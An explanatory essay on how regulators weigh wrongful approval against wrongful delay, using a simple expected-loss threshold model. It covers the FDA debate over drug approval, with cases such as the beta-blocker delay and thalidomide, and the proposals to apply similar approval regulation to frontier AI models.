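# Blame for wrongful approval and blame for wrongful delay in safety certification, from drugs to frontier AI

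## The two errors a certifier can make

Safety certification is regulation that requires a maker to get approval from a person or body, the certifier, before selling, releasing or further developing a product. Medicines are the best-known case. In the United States, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. Some researchers, companies and politicians have recently proposed something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

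A certifier must decide before anyone knows for sure how a product will turn out, so it will sometimes be wrong. A wrongful approval is the approval of a product that does more harm than good, and a wrongful delay is the rejection or holding back of a product that would have done more good than harm. Economists have long complained that the public and politicians punish wrongful approvals but hardly notice wrongful delays, so certifiers delay too much. Whether they are right depends on how the blame for each error compares with the harm it does, and a little algebra makes that comparison exact.

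| | Certifier approves | Certifier withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Product does more good than harm | Correct decision | Wrongful delay |
| Product does more harm than good | Wrongful approval | Correct decision |

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by the political scientists Carpenter and Ting, gives an example of each error from the FDA's history. The example of wrongful approval is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that its maker, Merck, withdrew worldwide in 2004 after a trial showed a doubled rate of heart attacks and strokes. The example of wrongful delay is beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload and which critics say the FDA kept from American patients for too long.

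"Wrongful approval" and "wrongful delay" are safer terms than "Type I error" and "Type II error". Much of the literature uses the numbered labels, but authors assign them in opposite ways, depending on which hypothesis they treat as the default. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* calls the approval of a harmful drug a Type 1 error. The economist Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, uses that label for the rejection or delay of a good drug, and East Carolina University's statistics lesson *Type I II Errors* assigns the labels the same way.

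### How the FDA approves a drug

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. Many other rules require tests without giving the regulator a veto, or restrict market entry without requiring tests. The combination matters because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so a firm that wants approval has reason to test more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers.

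A new drug is tested in the laboratory and on animals, then in trials on people. Phase 3 trials, the last and largest before approval, typically involve several hundred to about 3,000 participants. The company then submits an application with reports on all its studies, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. A review team then has six to ten months, according to FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each examine their own part of the file, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official makes the decision. The agency may approve the drug, or it may ask for more analysis or new studies, and some companies give up at that point. A company that disagrees can appeal. FDA's *Step 5* says that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety on the day of approval, so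 the agency goes on collecting reports of harm and inspecting factories, and it can add warnings to the label or take the drug off the market.

In this procedure the FDA sets its limit on the risk of harm indirectly, through the evidence it demands, rather than by stating a probability above which it will refuse a drug. From the 1960s the agency generally wanted two rigorous studies, the second to check that the first result was not due to chance. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reported that one study would become the default. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that one was already the most common number of supporting studies from 2017. Other things equal, a certifier that asks for one study instead of two accepts a larger chance of being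 wrong about the drug.

### The best rule for society

How large a chance should it accept? Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that the product does more harm than good. Let *H* be society's loss from a wrongful approval and *B* its loss from a wrongful delay, each measured against what the correct decision would have brought. If the certifier approves, society loses *H* with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *pH*. If the certifier withholds, society loses *B* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Approval is the better choice when

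*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*.

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *B*) < *B*, and dividing by *H* + *B* gives

*p* < *B* / (*H* + *B*) = 1 / (1 + *H*/*B*).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the highest probability of harm at which the certifier should still approve. It depends only on the ratio of the two losses, *H*/*B*, called the harm ratio. If the two errors are equally bad, the harm ratio is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful approval is three times as bad as a wrongful delay, the threshold falls to 25%.

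The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Pauker and Kassirer derived it for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treatment to a sick patient and *H* is its harm to a healthy one. Treating a healthy patient corresponds to approving a harmful product, and leaving a sick patient untreated corresponds to withholding a good product. The doctor's threshold is a minimum probability that treatment will help, and the certifier's is a maximum probability that approval will harm, so the two add up to 1. Both apply the general principle, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* takes from Bayesian decision theory, of choosing the action with the lowest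 expected loss.

No single harm ratio fits all products. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used American data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm from each error, then calculated how strict a drug trial should be for 25 of the most lethal conditions. Trials conventionally give an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best figure was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, where untreated patients have little to lose, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, so the convention was much too strict for the first and somewhat too loose for the second. They call it "uninformed and vacuous" to describe a regulator as too conservative or too aggressive without specifying these harms.

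Their 2.5% is the chance that a drug passes if it doesn't work, while the threshold concerns the chance that a drug is bad given that it has passed, so their percentages are not values of *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate drug in ten works, and that a trial passes 80% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 candidates, 80 good drugs and about 22 useless ones will pass, so a drug that has passed one trial still has a 22% chance of being useless. Passing a second trial would bring that below 1%.

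For drugs, the harm ratio may even be less than 1. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) assumes that rejecting effective drugs typically does much more social harm than approving ineffective ones, and it recommends a standard loose enough that about a quarter of approved drugs might not work. The bad product in that calculation is a drug that fails to help. A drug that kills some of the people who take it has a higher *H*, so its threshold should be lower.

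### The rule a certifier follows when it fears blame

So far the certifier has cared only about society's losses. Suppose instead that it cares only about its own. What it expects to suffer for an error is the chance that others find it at fault multiplied by the penalty if they do. The penalty need not be a legal one: the FDA's reviewers are immune from liability, as *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out, but a congressional hearing or a hostile television report can still do lasting damage to a career. Put this expected blame in place of *H* and *B* and the derivation goes through exactly as before. The certifier now approves when *p* is below

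1 / (1 + blame ratio),

where the blame ratio is the punishment it expects for a wrongful approval divided by the punishment it expects for a wrongful delay.

Suppose that wrongly approving a product and wrongly delaying it would do equal harm to society, so the harm ratio is 1 and the best threshold is 50%. Suppose also that the penalty for either error is the same, but that others trace nine in ten wrongful approvals to the certifier and only one in ten wrongful delays. The blame ratio is then 9, and the certifier's threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the FDA or any other certifier.

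Suppose this certifier reviews a product with a 30% chance of being harmful. If each error counts as one unit of loss, society's expected loss is 0.3 from approval and 0.7 from refusal, so society would prefer approval. The certifier gives wrongful approval nine times the weight, which raises the 0.3 to 2.7, so it refuses. It also refuses every other product with a probability of harm between 10% and 50%. Outside that range it decides as society would wish, approving below 10% and refusing above 50%. The damage therefore depends on both how lopsided the blame is and how many products fall between the two thresholds. A certifier with badly skewed incentives may do little harm if most of its cases are clear-cut.

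It is tempting to conclude that a certifier who faces nine times as much blame for one error as for the other must be biased. That doesn't follow. Hold the blame ratio at 9 and let the harm ratio vary:

| Harm ratio | Best threshold for society | Threshold at a blame ratio of 9 | The certifier is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | too cautious |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | about right |
| 19 | 5% | 10% | too lax |

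A certifier is too cautious only if its blame ratio exceeds the harm ratio, and too lax if its blame ratio is lower. Unequal blame is not in itself a bias, because a certifier should fear wrongful approvals nine times as much as wrongful delays if they are nine times as harmful.

Both sides of the dispute over the FDA therefore need to compare the harms of the two errors. *Drug Evaluations* makes the economic critique that the agency's system puts enormous stress on wrongful approvals and largely ignores the rejection of good drugs. That is a claim about the blame ratio, or something close to it, and it doesn't show that the agency is too cautious without a further claim about the harm ratio. (The exception is a certifier that expects no blame for delay. Its threshold is zero, so it would refuse anything with the slightest risk.) Defenders of the agency can't rely only on the fact that bad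 drugs kill people, since withholding good ones does too. Making the two kinds of blame equal would be an improvement for some products and a mistake for others, because a blame ratio of 1 is too low wherever a wrongful approval is the worse error.

### What the model leaves out

Many certifiers are physicians or engineers who care more about making the right decision than about avoiding blame, and governments sometimes try to protect that motive. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, a physician who spent fifteen years at the FDA, as saying that civil servants have lifetime tenure precisely so that they can consider only the public interest. He thinks it hasn't worked. If it works in part, the certifier gives some weight to society's losses and some to its own, and the ratio that governs its decisions is a weighted average of the harm ratio and the blame ratio. In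 the example above, equal weights would give a ratio of 5 and a threshold of about 17%, compared with 10% under blame alone, so the certifier would still err in the same direction, but by less.

Time is a more serious omission. The certifier in the model decides once, whereas a real one can usually wait and learn, and Carpenter and Ting point to a large literature on the choice between accepting a product now and gathering more information first. Return to the product with a 30% chance of harm and a harm ratio of 1. Suppose one further trial would show for certain whether the product is harmful, but the delay would forfeit a fifth of its benefits if it turns out to be good. Approving now carries an expected loss of 0.3, while waiting carries an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. The certifier should wait, even though 30% is well below the 50% threshold. So delaying a good product is wrongful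 only when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected loss that the information would prevent. The same reasoning can favour approval, because certifiers also learn from a product's use, and one that can withdraw a product quickly risks less by approving it.

A certifier can also grant partial approval. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, a company can bring a drug to market based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts benefit to the patient without showing it directly, but must then run a confirmatory trial, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains. This lets some patients have the drug early and limits what the certifier risks if it is wrong.

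The model also treats the set of submitted products as fixed. But companies decide what to submit by guessing what the regulator will accept, which is the main point of Carpenter and Ting's paper. A certifier that loosens its standard will soon receive more poor products, and one known to be strict may never see the products it would have rejected. Counting errors among submitted products therefore misses some of a threshold's effects.

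### From drugs to AI models

None of the algebra is specific to medicine. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay that he presented as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of the essay, he asked American lawmakers to require government agencies or licensed third parties to test the most advanced models. He also proposed a power to block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Mandatory tests and a veto together amount to approval regulation, and whoever held the veto would be a certifier.

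An AI certifier's task would differ from the FDA's in ways that affect the formula. A failed drug left on a shelf seldom hurts anybody, but someone can steal a trained model, or its developer can use it internally before release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run as well as before deployment. The certifier would then face a scaling decision about whether a developer may train, use internally or release a more capable model. They also doubt that anyone can yet attach probabilities to the harms of frontier AI as toxicologists can for liver damage. The value of *p* would therefore be partly guesswork, and a certifier with wide discretion over the estimate can shade it toward whichever decision is safer for the certifier.

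Whether such a body would be too cautious or too lax depends on three questions. The first is whether certifiers are in fact blamed more for wrongful approvals than for wrongful delays. The second is whether blame would push a certifier of AI models toward approval or delay, since its applicants and critics differ from those of a drug agency. The third is whether the supposed bias toward delay becomes a bias toward approval when the possible harm is a catastrophe, since the harm ratio may then exceed any blame ratio an official could face.

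## The argument that certifiers are too cautious

The idea that a certifier has more to fear from a wrongful approval than from a wrongful delay took its familiar form in 1973, in the work of economists who wanted to cut back or abolish the FDA. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), a spokesman for the American Medical Association had already told House hearings on drug safety in 1964 that withholding a valuable drug during long trials might cause more deaths than precise knowledge of its side effects would prevent. The economists added a reason to expect that nobody would correct such harmful delays.

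They criticized the Kefauver–Harris amendments of 1962, in which Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked. Until then, companies had only had to show that it was safe. Sam Peltzman (1973), an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure what the law had cost and saved. He reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had been prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug should have fallen over its first few years on the market as they found out. It barely fell, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman put the benefit at about $100 million a year and the cost at $350–450 million, most of it from a reduced flow of new drugs and of information about them.

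The economist Milton Friedman brought these findings to the public. In his Newsweek column of 8 January 1973, which Reason's *Trends* (1973) lists as "Frustrating Drug Advancement", he proposed abolishing the FDA. People in the drug business wrote to him with their own accounts of obstruction, but most of them wanted to reform the agency rather than abolish it. In *Barking Cats*, Friedman (1973) replied that this was like wanting a cat provided it barked. He thought that most FDA officials were able and public-spirited, but that political pressure determined what they did, so putting better people in charge would change little.

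He and Rose Friedman described that pressure in *Free to Choose* (1980), where they ask the reader to imagine being the official who decides. If you approve a drug that kills or maims, "your name will be spread over the front page of every newspaper." If you refuse a drug that would have saved many lives, the only people who know are its maker, whom the public will dismiss as greedy, and a few disgruntled chemists and physicians. The Friedmans conclude that anyone in that position, even with the best intentions, would reject good drugs to avoid a remote chance of approving a bad one that would make the news.

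### Why delays go unnoticed

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, by the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok, illustrates the same contrast with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy ill, television crews film him in his hospital bed, and if he dies, they interview his parents. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents will probably never learn that the drug existed. Tabarrok writes in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, that the victims of delay lie in "an invisible graveyard".

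Some of those victims can't be identified even in principle, because nobody ever developed the drug that would have saved them, and even an expert could not name it. Peltzman faced this difficulty when he testified before Senator Gaylord Nelson's subcommittee in 1973. Nelson demanded that he name one significant drug that the British had and Americans lacked, and told him that his case failed without such proof. Peltzman had mentioned two, but he protested that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed because of the law.

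The argument also holds that mistaken approvals are easier to detect than mistaken refusals. When patients take a bad drug, they fall ill, doctors report it, and the maker faces lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Nobody takes a drug that the certifier has withheld, so nothing happens to show that withholding it was wrong. Tabarrok concludes that mistaken approvals get corrected but mistaken refusals almost never do. If he is right, even a certifier that ignored blame and wanted only to learn from its errors would become more cautious, because almost all the errors it heard about would be mistaken approvals.

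When one country withholds approval, others often grant it, and their experience shows what was lost by waiting. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the American and British markets drug by drug for the decade after 1962 and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution. In 1973 an FDA official told Nelson's subcommittee that Americans were not missing any significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. The following year Richard Crout, the director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, appeared at a hearing with Wardell and withdrew that claim.

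Use does not always expose a harmful treatment, either. *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* (Hawkes, 2013) reported an estimate by researchers at Imperial College London of how many British patients had died because doctors followed a guideline on protecting the heart during operations. The guideline relied heavily on a trial led by a researcher who was later discredited. The Imperial researchers based their estimate on a 27% increase in the risk of death, and one of them, Darrel Francis, told the NEJM blog that nobody could reliably establish the true number of deaths. Some patients die after surgery anyway, so no family could attribute a death to the drug. The guideline covered drugs already on sale, but a certifier approving a new product could make the same mistake and go unnoticed for the same reason. Use exposes a bad product quickly when the harm is unusual,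 as thalidomide's was, but slowly when some patients would have suffered similar harm without it.

Drug companies know when the FDA is holding up a good product, but according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they hesitate to antagonise the agency or alarm investors by complaining, and usually supply whatever further data it wants. A company that complains will need the same reviewers' approval for its next drug. Suing is no easier. Klein and Tabarrok quote Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had worked both for the government and in private practice, as saying in 1970 that not one judge in a hundred would rule against the FDA once it had called a product dangerous. The Friedmans add that established firms benefit from strict standards, which keep out competitors. Companies can still press for approval in private, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a 1974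 Senate hearing that industry's pressure on the agency was a thousand times stronger than that of consumer groups. But private pressure doesn't expose officials to public blame for delay.

### What officials learned to fear

The last step in the argument is that staff notice which mistakes their colleagues suffer for and which decisions win praise. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, where it would have joined a market already established in Europe for the sedative. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA as a medical officer, thought the testing inadequate and withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of European babies. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a gold medal. Her refusal did not protect everyone, because the law let the company hand out the drug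 for research. According to Seidman, about 20,000 Americans received it, and ten women who had taken it from American sources early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

Kelsey was right, so her medal was not a reward for wrongful delay. It still affects the incentives, as a small extension of the model shows. Let *F* be the punishment an official expects for a wrongful approval, *D* the punishment for a wrongful delay, and *R* the reward for refusing a harmful drug. Approving carries an expected cost of *pF*. Refusing carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D* − *pR*. The official therefore approves when

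*p*(*F* + *R*) < (1 − *p*)*D*,

which means that the reward counts exactly as if it were extra punishment for a wrongful approval. Take the earlier certifier with a blame ratio of 9, so that *F* is 9 and *D* is 1. If *R* is also 9, the ratio that governs its decisions becomes 18, and its approval threshold falls from 10% to about 5%.

Credit for approving a good drug works the other way, because it adds to *D*. If that credit were also worth 9, the ratio would be 18/10, or 1.8, and the threshold would rise to about 36%. The critics seldom mention this kind of credit, yet one of their essays, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, begins by complaining that the press presents every important approval as an achievement of the FDA. That praise is worth something to a reviewer, though nobody knows how much.

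The best-known story from inside the agency comes from Henry Miller, a former FDA official. In the early 1980s he led the team reviewing human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. The team was ready to recommend approval four months after the application arrived, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but would not sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." This is an unusually clear case of an official weighing blame separately from harm. But the FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the supervisor's fear did patients little harm in this case.

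Miller's example of the error such officials dread is the swine flu vaccine, which the FDA approved in 1976. The vaccine prevented influenza, but a small number of recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a usually temporary form of paralysis. Newspapers, television programmes and Congress attacked both the makers and the regulators. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* (2010), Miller wrote that an error of this kind "can be a career killer", while keeping a good product from patients is usually "a nonevent". In his account of the vaccine, he names no FDA reviewer whose career it ended. The possibility may still be enough to frighten people, but his claim about the size of the penalty rests on his impression.

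Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner from 1973 to 1976, gave firmer evidence. He told a Senate hearing in 1974 that the agency could not find one instance in its history "where a Congressional hearing investigated the failure of FDA to approve a new drug." Hearings that criticised approvals had been so frequent in the previous ten years that the agency hadn't tried to count them. Schmidt thought the message to his staff could not be clearer. He had his own reasons to complain about Congress. According to the Ford Library, FDA employees had taken their grievances there, and hearings occupied him from the moment he took office. But his claim was about the public record, so anyone with a counterexample could have produced it. The nearest thing to a counterexample is in a footnote by Seidman, who says congressional interest probably helped to get L-dopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, approved.

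The FDA did face official criticism for slowness. In *Rx*, Wardell described a preliminary report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, which found excessive delays in the FDA's approval process after a two-year study. He counted eleven earlier public inquiries, most of which had found much the same. Those inquiries examined the process as a whole, though, and a reviewer probably worries less about a report on average review times than about a hearing on a drug he approved. The critics themselves acknowledge exceptions such as AIDS, where patients organised and protested.

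### The beta-blocker delay

The critics' standard example of a wrongful delay is the FDA's treatment of beta-blockers. At the time of Nelson's hearings in 1973, British doctors could prescribe practolol and oxprenolol. American doctors had propranolol, an older beta-blocker that was unsuitable for some patients with asthma or heart failure. The FDA suspected that several beta-blockers caused tumours, and it required long-term animal studies before approving more of them.

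In 1978 the FDA commissioner, Donald Kennedy, defended the policy in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He wrote that some of the drugs now appeared capable of causing tumours, and that the requirement had spared Americans a dangerous exposure because many patients would have taken them for years. Wardell answered in the same journal that proper use of practolol could be saving 10,000 American lives a year by preventing deaths among people who had already had a heart attack. He thought the side effects could be made trivial by comparison.

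Wardell's figure, or one like it, lies behind most of the death tolls in circulation. The method is to multiply the lives that the drug would save each year by the number of years of delay, and writers disagree about both:

- Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, counts three years and reaches about 30,000 deaths, which is Wardell's rate.
- The New American, a conservative magazine, starts from a claim it attributes to the FDA, that the beta-blocker it approved in 1981 might save up to 17,000 lives a year, and reaches as many as 100,000.
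- *How many people has the FDA killed today?* (2014), a blog post, gives a delay of eight years and a toll of 119,000, which it credits to Louis Lasagna of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. That is exactly seven times 17,000, so Lasagna may have multiplied the FDA's figure by seven years.

All these totals assume that patients would have received the drug. UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) reported that doctors were still failing to prescribe beta-blockers to many heart attack survivors two decades after the FDA's approval. *Deadly Overcaution* partly answers this objection by pointing out that if doctors take up a drug slowly, a delay in approval postpones every later level of use by the same interval. Slow adoption alone therefore does not reduce the toll, but permanent under-use does. If only half of the eligible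 patients ever get the drug, an estimate of 10,000 lives a year falls to 5,000.

The starting date matters more. *Deadly Overcaution* counts the delay from 1967, but in 1978 Wardell was still saying that it "now appears" that beta-blockers can prevent death after a heart attack. Doctors had first used them for chest pain, high blood pressure and irregular heartbeats, and the FDA can't have wrongly withheld a benefit in 1967 that nobody had yet demonstrated. Practolol is also an awkward example. By the time Wardell wrote, its maker had taken the tablets off general sale in Britain because they had damaged the eyes, skin and abdominal lining of some long-term users. The FDA had been looking for tumours and didn't foresee this harm, but a few years' wait did protect Americans from it.

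The method also leaves out the benefit of anything a review might find, so it produces a large number of lost lives for any review of a life-saving drug, however quick. *Deadly Overcaution* applies it to misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers. The essay takes the 10,000 to 20,000 deaths a year that the FDA attributed to such ulcers, assumes that the drug prevents 94% of them, and multiplies by the length of the review, nine and a half months. The result is 8,000 to 15,000 lives, even though the FDA had reviewed misoprostol much faster than usual.

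A cautious version of the beta-blocker estimate would halve Wardell's rate to allow for under-use and count only the three years between his article and the 1981 approval, which gives about 15,000 deaths. This figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that the example still holds without the exaggerations. If the extra animal tests were not worth having, the FDA made a very large mistake that the public hardly noticed.

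### Experiments on blame and sympathy

The critics' account relies on the claims that people condemn harmful acts more than harmful failures to act, and that they care more about a victim they can identify than about a statistic. Psychologists have tested both claims.

Ritov and Baron, in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), asked people to imagine an influenza epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but would itself kill some children, and participants stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Anyone who wanted only to minimise deaths should have accepted any rate below 10. Many people set a much lower limit, and the average among these reluctant participants was about 5. In effect, they counted a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from the disease. The result was similar when participants played a policymaker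 deciding for other people's children, which is close to a certifier's position. Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that flaws in the method had exaggerated this reluctance, and the two sides still disagree about its size.

Judgements of other people are more relevant to blame. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) wrote a story about a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a dish to which he knows the opponent is allergic. In one version he recommends the dish, and in another he says nothing when the opponent chooses it himself. The intention and the result are the same, but many readers judged the recommendation to be worse. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one version, and again found that readers judged the recommendation more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation. A meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022)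 found a similar average effect across 21 samples, with a wide margin of error. The effect was stronger for blame than for people's own decisions.

Omission bias supports the critics' argument only if withholding a drug counts as a failure to act, which depends on the law. Under the 1938 rules, a company could sell its drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period, so an official who did nothing let the drug through. Since the 1962 amendments, the FDA has had to actively approve a drug before it can be sold, so an official who does nothing keeps it off the market. The bias should therefore have made approval the riskier choice for an official after 1962, even without the memory of thalidomide.

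The evidence on identifiable victims has held up less well. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants $5 and invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found no difference. They asked about hypothetical donations rather than real ones, but an earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) had already found an average effect close to zero, with a correlation of 0.05.

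The argument about certifiers does not depend on the sympathy effect. Seidman explains why Congress favours visible victims partly on practical grounds. Grieving families can testify, and critics can trace the injury to a particular decision. Statistical victims can't appear at a hearing, even if senators care about them. Seidman also points out that this bias does not always favour caution. Governments spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner, but much less per life saved on making mines safer. When the victims of lax regulation are statistical, the same bias produces too little protection.

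### Unequal blame and unequal harm

Much of the testimony comes from people who opposed the FDA for other reasons. Miller became a fellow of the Hoover Institution, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigns against regulation. Friedman said he wanted no regulation of drugs of any kind, in a letter reproduced in *Quotations*, a collection of economists' remarks on the FDA. Their politics don't make them wrong, but they had no reason to collect stories of reviewers whose careers suffered because they opposed approval. In 1974, for example, eleven FDA scientists told senators that their superiors always supported them when they recommended approval and commonly harassed them when they questioned a drug. In 1977 an official inquiry found that managers had tried to "neutralize" reviewers who took an adversarial stance towards the industry, sometimes by unlawful means.

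The same episode suggests that fear of blame may not fully explain the delay in approving beta-blockers. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block heart drugs because he distrusted whatever the companies told him and believed there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. The official was acting on his convictions, with no sign that he feared blame, and approvals resumed after managers reorganised the division. Friedman had said that changing the people would make no difference. He could fairly have replied that the system tolerated this official for years, and that Congress investigated the managers who moved him aside.

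Some of the delay may have come from the law rather than from blame or personality. Crout told the 1974 hearing that any lag in important drugs was the inevitable result of the standards set by American law. A reviewer who asks for more trials because the statute requires "substantial evidence" is doing what Congress told him to. Peltzman's figures can't separate the effect of these standards from the effect of officials' fear, because he measured the effect of the law and did not examine how officials reached their decisions. Comparing the years before and after 1962 can't separate them either, because thalidomide changed the law and frightened officials at the same time.

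Still, the testimony, the hearings and the experiments on omission make it likely that FDA officials in this period expected more blame for a wrongful approval than for a wrongful delay. The critics offer much less evidence that the blame was more lopsided than the harm. *Deadly Overcaution* simply asserts that the two errors are equally serious because both lead to deaths. Klein and Tabarrok suppose that faster approval might cause hundreds of deaths and prevent thousands, but they present this as a possibility rather than an estimate.

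Peltzman tried to compare the harms, weighing an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major advances. *Free to Choose* reports that he found the evidence "unambiguous", but he was more tentative on safety. He thought it most prudent to conclude that the 1962 law had so far neither prevented much harm nor held back any extraordinary advance, though he suspected that faster progress would be worth a somewhat higher risk of disaster. Seidman calls the analysis highly speculative, since nobody knew how many disasters the law had averted or what price to put on them. In the 1970s, an economist on the staff of the government's review panel concluded that the available evidence did not allow a firm judgement on whether the law had helped or hurt consumers. Later economists have tried to do better by estimating how many lives were saved and lost because of faster reviews.

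## The argument that certifiers also pay for delay

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, agrees with the critics that its officials fear blame. "The crucial thing driving the FDA is safeguarding its reputation," he told the Harvard Gazette in *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), adding that reviews take a long time because the agency doesn't want to make visible mistakes. Unlike Friedman, he thinks delay also hurts the agency. People waiting for a drug can damage its reputation too, some of them very effectively.

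Carpenter (2007) argues in *Reputation and Power* that the FDA's power depends on its reputation for protecting patients and for scientific accuracy. It must maintain that reputation with several audiences. In his review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Henry Miller lists those that can affect the agency, such as Congress, the courts and the press, and those that the agency affects, such as drug companies and the public. A decision that pleases one audience may anger another. If the FDA asks for one more trial, a consumer group that distrusts the industry may welcome this, while patients who expect to die before the trial ends will not.

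Drug companies have mixed feelings about strict regulators. They want their own drugs approved quickly, but Carpenter points out that doctors who lose confidence in new drugs will stick with old ones or turn to surgery. A trusted regulator therefore makes an approval more valuable to the company that gets it.

### The cost of waiting

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) treats approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which the regulator repeatedly chooses between approving now and waiting to learn more. Political pressure makes waiting less attractive to the regulator.

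Suppose, for example, that an agency would lose 100 units of reputation if it wrongly approved a drug. The first month of review lowers the chance of such an error by 4 percentage points, the second by 2, and the next three by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, because reviewers check the likeliest problems first. The five months therefore reduce the agency's expected loss by 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 units. If complaints about delay reduce its reputation by 0.4 units a month, it will review the drug for four months and approve it if it finds nothing wrong. If a patient group raises that loss to 1.5 units a month, the agency will stop after two months, even though the drug is no safer. Patients with an equally serious disease but no organisation will wait twice as long.

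This account still treats the two kinds of blame as unequal. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) calls approval "reputationally irreversible", because once the FDA has approved an unsafe drug, even a quick recall won't repair the damage and may add to it by admitting the mistake. Complaints about delay, however, largely stop once the agency approves the drug. Carpenter claims that the ratio between the two kinds of blame varies by disease, and that for some diseases the blame for delay is strong enough to change what officials do.

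The economist Robin Hanson complains in *Regulator Status* that Carpenter's book avoids the question of whether drug regulation is too strict or too weak. Hanson thinks the FDA earned its reputation through scientific prestige rather than skill in weighing the benefits of regulation against its drawbacks. An agency could guard that kind of reputation carefully and still regulate too strictly or too weakly.

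### Which patients wait less

Carpenter tested his account in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), using 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. He used duration models to estimate how review times varied with the characteristics of the drug, the disease and the political situation. After he controlled for many clinical factors, reviews were shorter when the richest organisation representing the disease had more money and when the press covered the disease more. Review times also varied with the number of groups representing the disease, but not linearly. The party and ideology of congressional majorities, oversight committees and presidents made no detectable difference.

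"The better organized and more newsworthy patients tend to get quicker results," Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette. His favourite example is that the FDA took longer over asthma drugs than over arthritis drugs. Asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays, but its sufferers tended to be younger and poorer, while people with arthritis were older, richer and more politically active.

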